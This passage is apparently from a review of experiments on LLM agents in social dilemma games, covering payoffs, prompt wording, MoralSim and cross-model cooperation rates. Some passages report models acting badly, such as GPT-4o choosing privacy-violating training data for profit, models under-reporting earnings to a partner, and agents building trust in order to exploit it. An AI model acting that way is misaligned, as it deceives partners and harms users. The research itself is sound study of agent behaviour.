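# How LLM agents trade cooperation against self-interest when incentives conflict

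## Games in which private gain and group gain conflict

An LLM agent is a large language model that a program calls repeatedly to choose actions, with the history so far in its prompt. Firms have begun to let such agents shop, negotiate and buy supplies for a person or an organisation (the agent's principal). Sometimes the action that most benefits the agent or its principal leaves the group worse off. Researchers study what agents do in these cases by having them play short games from game theory and experimental economics, in which the payoffs set private gain against group gain, and counting how often the agents choose each.

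Suppose many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to one online service that can answer only a limited number per minute. An assistant that sends as many requests as it can finishes its own user's work sooner. If most assistants do this, the service delays requests, and every user waits longer than if all the assistants had held back. The assistants do not know one another, have no way to agree on limits, and act too fast for users to approve each request. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to motivate its experiments. Crawlers gathering training data for language models have caused a similar problem, overloading small code-hosting sites and taking some of them down.

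Economists call a game a social dilemma when each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everybody does. A player who cooperates gives up some individual gain to help the group, and a player who defects takes that gain and leaves the group worse off.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The smallest social dilemma has two players, who choose at the same moment without seeing each other's choice. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, a benchmark of cooperation among LLM agents, use these payoffs, with A's payoff first in each cell:

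| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting in both cases. Game theorists call an action dominated if another action gives the player more whatever the others do, so here cooperating is dominated and defecting is dominant. B faces the same payoffs, so if both players care only about their own payoffs, they both defect and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 2 each by cooperating.

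Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. A player who switches to cooperation alone lowers their payoff from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who defects alone raises their payoff from 2 to 3.

The payoffs vary between experiments. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if defecting on a cooperator earns the most, followed by mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating with a defector. Researchers often also require two rounds of mutual cooperation to earn a player more than one round of exploiting the other and one of being exploited,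 a condition set out in Dal Bó and Fréchette's (2016) *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Without it, two players could do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

### The public goods game

With more than two players the usual test is the public goods game. Each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who put in nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran it with 7 agents, 20 tokens each per round and a factor of 1.6. If all seven share one pool, a player's payoff is

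payoff = 20 − own contribution + (1.6 × sum of all contributions) / 7

If all seven players contribute their 20 tokens, the pool of 140 grows to 224 and returns 32 to each player, compared with the 20 each keeps if nobody contributes. If one player keeps all 20 tokens while the other six give theirs, the pool of 120 grows to 192 and returns about 27.4 to each player. The player who gave nothing also has the original 20, for a total of about 47.4. Researchers call this free-riding, which means contributing little or nothing while benefiting from what others contribute. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count an agent as a free-rider when it gives 5 tokens or fewer.

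| How many of the other six give all 20 tokens | Payoff from giving all 20 | Payoff from giving nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| 3 | 18.3 | 33.7 |
| 0 | 4.6 | 20.0 |

The gap between the last two columns is about 15.4 tokens in every row. Each token a player gives returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the giver, for a net loss of about 0.77. The other six players gain about 0.23 each, or about 1.37 in total, so the group gains 0.6 overall. Giving nothing is therefore the dominant strategy, and the only Nash equilibrium is that nobody gives. At least five of the seven players must contribute fully for the contributors to do better than if nobody had given.

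The factor has to lie between 1 and the number of players. At 1 or below, giving would not enlarge the total. At the number of players or above, a token would return at least its full value to the giver, and the conflict would disappear. (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add a second stage with 20 further tokens, which is why they report 52 and 40 where the calculation here gives 32 and 20.)

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that a public goods game with two players and two actions is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. For example, if two players have 3 tokens each, can contribute all or nothing, and the pool is multiplied by 4/3, the payoffs are those in the prisoner's dilemma table above with 2 added to each.

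### Shared stocks and shared risks

In the common-pool game, players harvest from a stock that regrows, such as a forest. In Willis and colleagues' version, four players start with a full stock of 16 units. Each round, a restrained player takes one eighth of the stock and an intensive player takes a quarter. The remaining *s* units then grow by 2*s*(1 − *s*/16), up to the limit of 16. If all four players are restrained, they take 2 units each, and the remaining 8 grow back to 16. If all four are intensive, they take 4 each and the stock is gone for good. If only one is intensive, that player takes 4 and the others take 2 each, leaving 6 units that regrow only to 13.5, so everyone's next harvest is smaller. The intensive player keeps all of the extra harvest but bears only part of the later loss.

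In the collective-risk game, each of four players can either keep 1 unit or pay it towards preventing a disaster. If at least half of them pay, every player receives 2, whether or not that player paid. With exactly two payers, the payers end with 2 and the free-riders with 3. With only one payer, that player ends with 0 and the others with 1, so the group's total is lower than if nobody had paid. Paying is not a dominated action, because a player who knows that exactly one other will pay does better by paying too, ending with 2 instead of 1. The game therefore has two kinds of equilibrium, one where nobody pays and one where exactly two players do. In the second kind, each player would prefer to be one of the two who don't pay.

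Group totals differ so much between these games that they are hard to compare directly. Willis and colleagues rescale each total so that 0 is the lowest the game allows and 1 is the highest, and call the result welfare efficiency.

### A known last round and an uncertain end

When a game is repeated, a player can respond to a defection in a later round. How much this changes the game depends on whether the players know when it ends. In a prisoner's dilemma announced to last ten rounds, defecting is dominant in round ten, as it is in a single game, because there is no later round. Both players can foresee this, so nothing they do in round nine can alter round ten, and they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same argument carries back to round one. This reasoning, called backward induction, predicts defection throughout for two players who care only about their own payoffs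 and who each expect the other to reason the same way.

The argument for defecting in every round of a repeated game with a known end can fail when a player is unsure what type of opponent they face. Embrey and colleagues cite a 1982 result by Kreps and others that, under this uncertainty, cooperating for a number of rounds can be part of an equilibrium. A player may then cooperate early to build a reputation and defect at the end.

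When players don't know which round will be the last, the backward argument has no round to start from. Experimenters create this uncertainty with a continuation probability, the chance after each round that another follows. At a continuation probability of 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average. Suppose a player faces a partner who cooperates until the first defection and then always defects. Under the payoffs in the first table, cooperating throughout earns an expected 8 points, while defecting throughout earns 3 in the first round and an expected total of 3 in later rounds. Cooperation is the better choice against this partner whenever the continuation probability is above one half. Other conditional strategies can also support cooperation, including tit-for-tat, which did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Changes to the rules, such as binding contracts, can support it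 too. But mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so the theory allows for cooperation but does not predict it.

Experiments on language models differ in whether the number of rounds is known in advance, so their cooperation rates (the share of decisions in which an agent cooperates) are hard to compare. Affonso states the total number of rounds in the prompts. Tewolde and colleagues use a weighted coin flip after each round of their repeated games to decide whether another follows.

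### How people play

People cooperate more than these predictions imply. They cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contribute about 38% of their endowment in public goods games. Even in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma with a known end, 10 to 20% still cooperate. Affonso compares all three figures with the choices of language models, and the review *Generative Agent-Based Models for Complex Systems Research* (2024) makes the same comparison using the 37% figure.

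The figures are averages over very different games. The 37% comes from Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), which pools 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Larger and later samples often give higher numbers. *Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (2018) reports that 49.7% of women and 45.2% of men cooperated among 7,322 people who played one-shot games online. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied the payoffs across eight games and found cooperation rates of 28 to 49% among students and 40 to 64% among online workers. Whether a model that cooperates 45% of the time is above the human average therefore depends on which sample it is compared with.

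Researchers also disagree about which payoffs matter. Mengel found that differences in cooperation between one-shot games were best explained by the risk of cooperating while the other player defects. On the LSE business blog, Mengel attributed this to people's worry about being the "sucker". Gächter and colleagues reanalysed Mengel's data using only the games that meet both conditions for a prisoner's dilemma given above. The effect of risk was no longer significant, though only 36 games were left. In their own experiments, cooperation depended most reliably on how much more mutual cooperation paid than mutual defection.

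The public goods figure comes from *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003), a meta-analysis of 27 studies and 711 groups. Contributions were higher when givers got back more of each token they contributed (0.23 in the worked example), when participants could communicate, and when groups stayed the same. They were lower among experienced participants.

The last-round figure depends even more on experience, and 10 to 20% is only a rough guide. In the earlier experiments that Embrey and colleagues collected, 10 to 37% of people cooperated in the last round of their first repeated game, and 0 to 27% did so in the last round of their final game. In their own experiment, the rate fell from 8.0% in the first fifteen repeated games to 3.6% in the next fifteen.

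People cooperate more when they do not know which round will be the last. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reports human cooperation rates of 37.6% with a continuation probability of 0.75 and 21.4% with four announced rounds, although games in both designs last four rounds on average. The effect of the continuation probability grows with experience. From data on 2,415 participants, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising it from about 0.1 to 0.9 adds some 14 percentage points to first-round cooperation in the first repeated game and 61 points in the fifteenth. It is not obvious whether a language model should be compared with novice or experienced players, because it usually starts each game without earlier games to learn from, but its training text contains many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma.

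### What "self-interest" means for a language model

Unlike people in these experiments, a language model does not keep its earnings, so a researcher who calls a model selfish has to say whose interest its choices serve.

The simplest measure of an agent's self-interest is the points named in the prompt. Some prompts tell the agent to maximise its own points, some tell it to maximise the group's total, and some state no goal. An agent that defects after being told to maximise its own points is following its instructions.

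In practice, the points often stand for a principal's money or time. Willis and colleagues model this by having each LLM write strategies under a "selfish" or a "collective" instruction, as a user might give an assistant a general direction and leave the details to it. An assistant that takes more than its share of a common service may be acting loyally for its user. But a higher score for the agent doesn't always serve the principal. If a firm runs forty assistants on the same service and all forty overuse it, they slow the firm's own work.

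Researchers also use "self-interest" to mean a tendency left by training. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents the rules and the history of play but deliberately gave them no goal, and they attribute the cooperation they saw to an inherent tendency of the models. Affonso likewise traces differences between models to the way each developer trains them. The inference is reasonable, but a prompt that states no goal can still suggest one. A model may read a list of token payoffs as a request to earn tokens, in which case the experiment measures how the model interprets such prompts as much as how it weighs its own gain against the group's.

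A model's behaviour in games cannot settle whether it has interests of its own. Even for human participants, Gächter and colleagues make "no claim" about how money payoffs relate to utility in a broader sense. Inferring motives from choices is harder still with models, because one choice can have several causes. For example, Affonso suggests that models that keep cooperating in a known last round may treat cooperation as a value in itself, but concedes that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction.

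## How the choice is put to a model, and how wording changes it

A language model receives a game only as text, so two experimenters who use the same payoffs can still give it different problems. Each has to name the actions, describe the players, present the history and decide whether to state a goal. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) sets out a procedure that later experiments have built on.

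### One trial, step by step

In Akata and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 8 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one player defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 0. A program writes these payoffs out for the model in plain sentences, listing the points each player wins under each of the four combinations of choices. The sentences also include the rules that the model will play ten rounds with the same player and can choose Option J or Option F.

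Below the rules, the program adds a sentence for each finished round, giving both choices and both scores. It then adds the current round number and a question about which option the model chooses. The model completes the answer with a single letter. Of the two possible letters, the program takes the one to which the model assigns the higher probability as the move.

The program sends the second player the same question with the roles reversed, and shows neither player the other's choice until both have chosen. It then calculates the points, adds the round to both histories and sends the question again. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the history in the prompt is its only source of information about its partner.

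Other researchers let the model write before it answers. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, ask it to think step by step and to put its choice after the word "Answer", where a program can find it. When a reply contains no valid choice, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, retry once and, if that also fails, record a defection. Under that rule, a model that often breaks the answer format will look more selfish than it is.

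Experimenters also set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Akata and colleagues set it to 0, so a repeated prompt nearly always gets the same reply. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, set it to 0.8 and asked each question 300 times, which let them estimate how often a model would cooperate.

### Labels, order and partners

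Akata and colleagues label the options J and F instead of "cooperate" and "defect" because those words carry a judgement and models have seen them in many discussions of this game. A model may still favour one letter, or whichever option comes first. In the team's tests, several smaller open models, including Falcon and the smaller versions of Llama 2, picked the first option more than 95% of the time, whatever it was. If cooperation had always come first, these models would have seemed to cooperate almost every time. The team left them out of the main experiments.

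For the remaining models, the team shuffled the order of the options, swapped the letters labelling them, and replaced points with dollars or coins. It also tried two cover stories, longer games and explicit goals. These changes tested GPT-4's refusal to cooperate again with a partner that defects once and then always cooperates. When the team varied the letters and the currency, both players cooperated in at most 10% of rounds in every version except two that used coins.

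When the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating after its partner defected. The payoffs were the same, but GPT-4 could now read the defection as a mistake.

The partner can be a copy of the same model (self-play), a different model (cross-play), or a short program that follows a fixed rule, such as always defecting. A scripted partner follows the same rule with every model, so differences in the results come from the models, but it reacts only in ways its author planned. In self-play both players react, but a high cooperation rate may only mean that both copies started by cooperating and never faced a defection. Akata and colleagues used all of these partners, and also had 195 people play against GPT-4.

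### What experimenters count

The cooperation rate leaves out the order of moves. An agent that cooperates for five rounds and then exploits its partner for five has a rate of 50%, and so does an agent that alternates. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent may cooperate only to build trust that it can exploit later. Their benchmark of 24 games, *M3-BENCH*, therefore uses another model to score the agent's written reasons and messages, in addition to measuring its moves with fixed rules. This can expose a plan to exploit the partner, provided the written reasons reflect what drives the choice.

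In public goods games, researchers usually report the average share of tokens that players contribute. An average of 50% can come from an agent that always gives half or from one that alternates between giving everything and giving nothing. Backmann and colleagues recalculated their results counting only full contributions. GPT-4o often gave only part of its money, so its score dropped markedly, while DeepSeek-R1's score hardly changed.

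Payoffs can mislead in the opposite direction, because a high score can reflect behaviour that another study would report as a failure to cooperate. Akata and colleagues divide a model's score by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player earns that maximum, 10 points a round, by defecting against a partner who cooperates. An agent that does this every round scores 1, while two agents that always cooperate score 0.8 each. GPT-4 scored highest of five models on the prisoner's dilemma family of games, which the team attributed to its being "particularly unforgiving and selfish".

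### The stated goal as a weight

Some prompts also state what the agent should try to achieve. A formula that Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use for agents with mixed motives makes the effect of such a sentence precise. The agent values an outcome at

u = a × own payoff + (1 − a) × group payoff

where *a* lies between 0 and 1. An agent with *a* = 1 cares only about its own payoff, and one with *a* = 0 cares only about the group's. Suppose the group payoff is the two players' total. The first prisoner's dilemma in the previous section, with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, then has these values for the agent:

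| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4 − 2*a* | 3 − 3*a* |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 2 − *a* |

Cooperating is better in both columns when the weight *a* is below one half, and defecting is better in both when *a* is above it. A small change in *a* that crosses one half therefore turns an agent that always cooperates into one that always defects.

The switching point depends on the payoffs. In the public goods game with seven players and a factor of 1.6, contributing is worthwhile only if *a* is below about 0.44. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 that Affonso and Ye and colleagues use give two switching points. An agent should always cooperate if *a* is below one third and always defect if *a* is above three quarters. Between those values, it does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating with a defector.

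An experimenter who writes "maximise your total points" sets *a* to 1. In a game played once, the result then measures only whether the model read the payoffs correctly and followed the instruction. In a repeated game, the model also has to work out whether cooperating now will earn it more points later.

When the instruction is to "maximise the group's total", *a* is 0 and the dilemma disappears. The total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is best whatever the partner chooses. An agent that still defects has misread the game or ignored the instruction. Such an experiment tests competence and reveals little about what the model would do if left to decide for itself. Willis and colleagues give their models a "collective" instruction of this kind.

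If the prompt states no goal, the model has to decide how to weigh self-interest against cooperation. Backmann and colleagues give no goal, but in one of their scenarios the model is the chief executive of an AI company that earns 1 unit for each new user. GPT-4o chose to train on data that violated users' privacy, and explained that this would "maximize potential profit". Nobody had asked it to maximise profit, but it may have inferred that a chief executive is supposed to.

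Whether the prompt states a goal accounts for much of the disagreement between studies. Models told to maximise their own points in a single game mostly defect, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who stated no goal, saw some models keep contributing to a common pool. The difference does not show that the first models are selfish and the second generous, because the first were following an instruction and the second were acting by default.

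The goal in the prompt does not fully explain how often models cooperate, though. Every prompt in Ye and colleagues' experiments tells the model to maximise its own points, yet in one version copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time. Backmann and colleagues gave their models no goal, and those models cooperated between 0 and 34% of the time in the neutral versions of the games.

### This round or all rounds

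A goal also covers a period of time. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, varied that period with agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. In one game, agents bid for shares of a resource. Each agent pays its bid and receives a share proportional to it. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2 and both bid 0.5, each gets half, for a net gain of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but the net gain rises to 0.9. However, either agent could then gain about 1.2 by raising its own bid to about 0.35, so low bids are not stable in a single round. The Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.5.

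Agents prompted to maximise their payoff for the current round and ignore future rounds settled at the Nash equilibrium. Those prompted to seek the highest total over all rounds changed their moves slowly, and where they ended up depended on their first move. When agents had no information about the number of rounds, play became unstable.

Under a third prompt, the agents all lowered their bids and came close to the highest possible total payoff. Yao and colleagues conclude that LLM agents tend to cooperate when the prompt covers several rounds and makes clear that one agent's gain need not be another's loss. But the prompt also included an explanation that everyone profits if all bids fall, advice to signal cooperation with a low bid, and instructions to match low bids and punish high ones, so an agent that did this was following a strategy it had been given. The experiment shows that a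 prompt can produce cooperation without communication between the agents, but it cannot separate the effect of covering several rounds from the effect of the advice.

Yao and colleagues also used the agents' moves to estimate how much weight they gave the other player's payoff, from 0 for none to 1 for as much as their own. In the market game they used, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The estimated weight rose from 0 in the first round to 1 in the fifth, as the firms cut output from 5 units each to 3.75, the level that maximizes their combined profit. It fell to 0.6 near the end of the game, which the agents knew was coming, and to 0 in the last round. If these estimates are right, the weight is not a fixed trait of the model, even under a single prompt. But the same moves would fit an agent that cares only about its own total payoff and cooperates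 as long as doing so raises it.

### Stories and characters

Researchers noticed early on that how the players were described could matter as much as the payoffs. In 2023 Steve Phelps and Yvan Russell gave GPT-3.5 personas, which are short descriptions of characters, before it played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The characters were altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish, and the model's behaviour shifted somewhat in the direction described.

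Lorè and Heydari varied the social setting instead. They placed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in five situations: a summit between heads of state, a meeting of two chief executives, talks between industry leaders on environmental rules, a conversation between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. They combined each situation with four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and one in which cooperating is best for the player as well as the pair. They ran each combination 300 times, which gave 6,000 decisions per model.

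GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in the game where cooperating gave it a higher payoff, and the setting influenced its choices more than the payoffs did. GPT-4 was influenced more by the payoffs than by the setting, except that it cooperated every time in every game when the setting was between friends. It justified this by citing the value of a lasting friendship, although the game description gave it no reason to expect any later benefit. Llama 2 responded to both the setting and the payoffs, and the friendship setting was again the strongest single influence.

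A model might treat the word "friend" as information about the future, which would change its view of the game; as a reason to care about the other player, which would change its *a*; or as a cue for how friends usually behave in text. The experiment cannot distinguish between these interpretations.

### MoralSim: when the paying action is wrong

Lorè and Heydari's settings make cooperation more or less natural, but they do not make defection wrong. Backmann and colleagues built MoralSim to study games in which it is. The model plays John, whose partner or competitor is called Kate, in one of three situations:

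- **Contract.** Two business partners have signed an agreement to report their monthly earnings truthfully and share them. Either can under-report and keep the difference.
- **Green production.** Two makers of a household cleaner advertise it as environmentally safe. Each can save money by making it harmful or by paying too little towards a shared treatment plant.
- **Privacy.** Two AI companies can train on private data to win users, or pay less than they should into a fund that protects users' privacy.

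The team ran each situation as a prisoner's dilemma and as a two-player public goods game, along with a neutral version of each game. In the green prisoner's dilemma with 88 customers, two honest firms get 44 each. If one firm cheats, it gets 66 and the other gets 22. If both cheat, the press finds out and they get 30 each.

The partner either always cooperates or always defects. Half of the experiments add that a company goes bankrupt if its income in any month falls below 20. Two games, each in four versions, with two types of partner and with or without the bankruptcy rule, make 32 combinations. Nine models played each combination five times. The score is the share of rounds in which the model took the moral action or, in the public goods game, the average share of the required amount that it contributed.

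| Model | Neutral version (%) | Moral situations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

Every model cooperated more when cheating was morally wrong as well as harmful to the other side, but none did so reliably, and the averages hide large differences between conditions. In the public goods version of the contract, o3-mini reported all its earnings in every round, whatever the partner did and whether or not it could go bankrupt. In the prisoner's dilemma version, it was honest with an honest partner in every round, but in no rounds once bankruptcy was possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet respected privacy in every round of the prisoner's dilemma with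 a cooperative competitor, but in only 1.7% of rounds when bankruptcy was possible. GPT-4o kept the contract in every round with an honest partner and in 6.7% of rounds with a dishonest one.

All nine models behaved less morally in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. Backmann and colleagues suggest two reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model cannot contribute part of the amount. The prompt also has to list the wrong action as an option, such as "Report zero earnings", and a model may treat that as permission. In the public goods game, the model has to come up with cheating on its own. If the second explanation is right, a company that gives an agent a list of possible actions could make the bad ones more likely by including them.

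Most models behaved best in the contract situation and worst in the privacy one. This ranking is odd if the score reflects concern about harm, because breaking the contract hurts only the other player, while misconduct in the other two situations harms the public. Backmann and colleagues point out that the players are partners under the contract and competitors in the other situations. The contract is also the only situation in which the model has made a promise.

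In all three moral situations, the public goods game returns to the players exactly what they paid in. If John pays 93 and Kate pays nothing, each gets 46.5 back. Contributing moves money from one player to the other without changing their total, so in money terms this is not a social dilemma. Any benefit goes to people outside the game, such as the users whose privacy the fund protects. The scores therefore measure whether a model will bear a cost to do what the prompt presents as right, not whether it will help its group earn more.

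Backmann and colleagues also tested whether the exact wording mattered. They had GPT-4o write three paraphrases of two prompts and ran them on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Scores moved by 1.8 percentage points on average, which they take as a sign of high consistency. But the test was easy to pass, because only one of the four original scores had much room to move both up and down. Under the original prompts, both models scored 100% in one game, while in the other DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.7% and GPT-4o scored 75%.

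### An audit of small changes

Ye and colleagues tested wording much more thoroughly. They had four models (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2) play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, repeating the game 30 times per condition. Each model played against a copy of itself and against four scripted partners: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move.

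The researchers changed three parts of the prompt. The first was the layout of a persona, which appeared as prose, a bulleted list or a small table. The persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent. The second was the description of the actions. The standard version used "cooperate" and "defect", a moral version used "cooperate fairly" and "exploit the other person for personal gain", and another described the choice in terms of risk. The third was the history, which appeared as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics.

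The table below gives the resulting changes in cooperation between copies of the same model, in percentage points. An asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: prose to list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Persona: prose to table | −1.2* | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Persona: list to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3* | −6.3* |
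| Actions: standard to moral | +19.3 | +0.8* | −9.0* | +2.2 |
| Actions: standard to risk | +4.7* | +3.3 | −7.5* | −6.7 |
| History: largest gap between any two layouts | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as prose and in 23.0% when it was written as a list. The wording also differs slightly. The prose mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, while the list puts "Stay strategic and competitive" on its own line, which may emphasize it more. But the table has almost the same line, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about as often with the table as with the prose. For GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, most of the effect therefore seems to come from the layout. Gemini cooperated equally often with the list and the table, and much less with either than with the prose, so the rewording may explain the difference for that model.

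Calling the actions fair or exploitative had a clear effect only on GPT-5.2. This is surprising because moral situations raised every model's score in MoralSim. But MoralSim's prompts give the model a signed contract or a public to protect, while the moral version here only renames two moves in an abstract game and keeps the instruction to maximise points.

The effect of wording also depended on the partner. Switching the persona from prose to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against the scripted partners and by 75 against a copy of itself, probably because each copy reacts to the other's defections, so a small initial difference grows. For DeepSeek, the effect was smaller against a copy than against the scripted partners.

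For GPT-5.2, switching from prose to a table had the opposite pattern, making a difference of 1 point in self-play and 59 points on average against the scripted partners. Testing the model only against itself would have made the two layouts look interchangeable. Two copies that both start by cooperating may never reach the situations where the layout changes their choices.

### What one cooperation rate can support

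A cooperation rate measured under one prompt is evidence of how a model behaves with that wording, those payoffs and that partner. It can show that a behaviour is possible, for example that copies of GPT-5.2 can sustain cooperation over ten rounds even when each has the goal of maximising its own points. It can also support a comparison if the experimenter changes only one thing. MoralSim made such a comparison and found that the threat of bankruptcy makes models less moral. That finding is firmer than any single percentage in the study because it held for all nine models.

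A single cooperation rate cannot establish how cooperative a model is in general or safely rank it against other models. In MoralSim's neutral games, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated more often than GPT-4o (34.0% to 20.1%), but in the moral situations GPT-4o cooperated more often (68.1% to 55.8%). Adjusting both models' rates by the same amount to account for wording would not reproduce this reversal.

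Ye and colleagues propose that researchers first state their conclusion, then list the prompt changes that should not affect it, and then report whether it holds under those changes. For a claim about how selfish an agent is, the list would include changes to how the persona is laid out and what the actions are called. Changes to the stated goal belong in a separate group, because they alter what the agent has been asked to do.

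## How models differ, and how they answer a partner's moves

Because the layout of a prompt can shift a cooperation rate by 75 points, a fair comparison has to give every model the same prompts. Affonso did this with 25 models from seven developers, which made 826,990 decisions in 51,906 matches of 38 games. Ten of the games set private gain against group gain: four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, three public goods games, a shared stock that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. The other 28 covered coordination, auctions, bargaining, trust, fairness, risk and strategic reasoning. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the letters labeling the options changed at random between matches.

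### From 1.5% to 71.5%

In the ten cooperation games, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 71.5%. The models' scores varied much less in the coordination games, where players usually do best by matching each other's choice (0.62 to 0.85), and on an index of competitiveness (0.28 to 0.38).

Affonso reports a 48-fold gap in cooperation between models, but that ratio depends heavily on GPT-5 Nano's very low rate. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3% of the time, the gap would have been 24-fold. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is less sensitive to one extreme model. Affonso reports 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic reasoning, and the 25 cooperation rates give about 0.5. Cooperation therefore does vary more across models than the other two measures, though the difference is less dramatic than "48-fold"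 suggests. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, also found substantial differences among seven frontier models, in more than 200,000 decisions.

The table gives all 25 cooperation rates, in percent.

| Developer | Cheaper models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 39.8; the same with thinking: 39.3 | Sonnet 4.5: 69.0; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.6: 71.5 |
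| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-5.4: 48.4 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3; 2.5 Flash: 28.5; the same with thinking: 26.5; 3 Flash: 56.8 | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2; 3.1 Pro: 35.7 |
| Others | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4; Ministral 14B: 37.5; DeepSeek R1: 36.6; DeepSeek V3: 31.0; Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9 | |

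The two columns of rates are not directly comparable. To save money, Affonso ran the nine larger models only against scripted partners, once for each combination of game and partner. The 16 cheaper models also played themselves and one another, five times per combination, so their partners included GPT-5 Nano and other models that hardly ever cooperate. A model that answers defection with defection will look less cooperative against these partners.

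Affonso's figures on conditional cooperation allow a rough correction for the partners each model met. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time right after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time right after its partner defected. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were 68.5% and 5.1%. Opus 4.6 was replying to a cooperative move 72% of the time and Haiku 4.5 only 50% of the time. If both had faced partners who cooperated half the time, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated in about 49% of its replies and Haiku 4.5 in about 37%, which would shrink the gap between them from 32 points to 12. This probably corrects too much, because some scripted partners cooperated more with Opus 4.6 in return for its own cooperation. Still, much of the apparent difference between Anthropic's cheap and expensive models may come from the partners they met.

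The rates also combine games in which cooperation means different things. In the "harsh" prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 7 for exploiting a cooperator and 3 for mutual cooperation, so a pair would do better by taking turns exploiting each other (3.5 each per round on average) than by always cooperating.

### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

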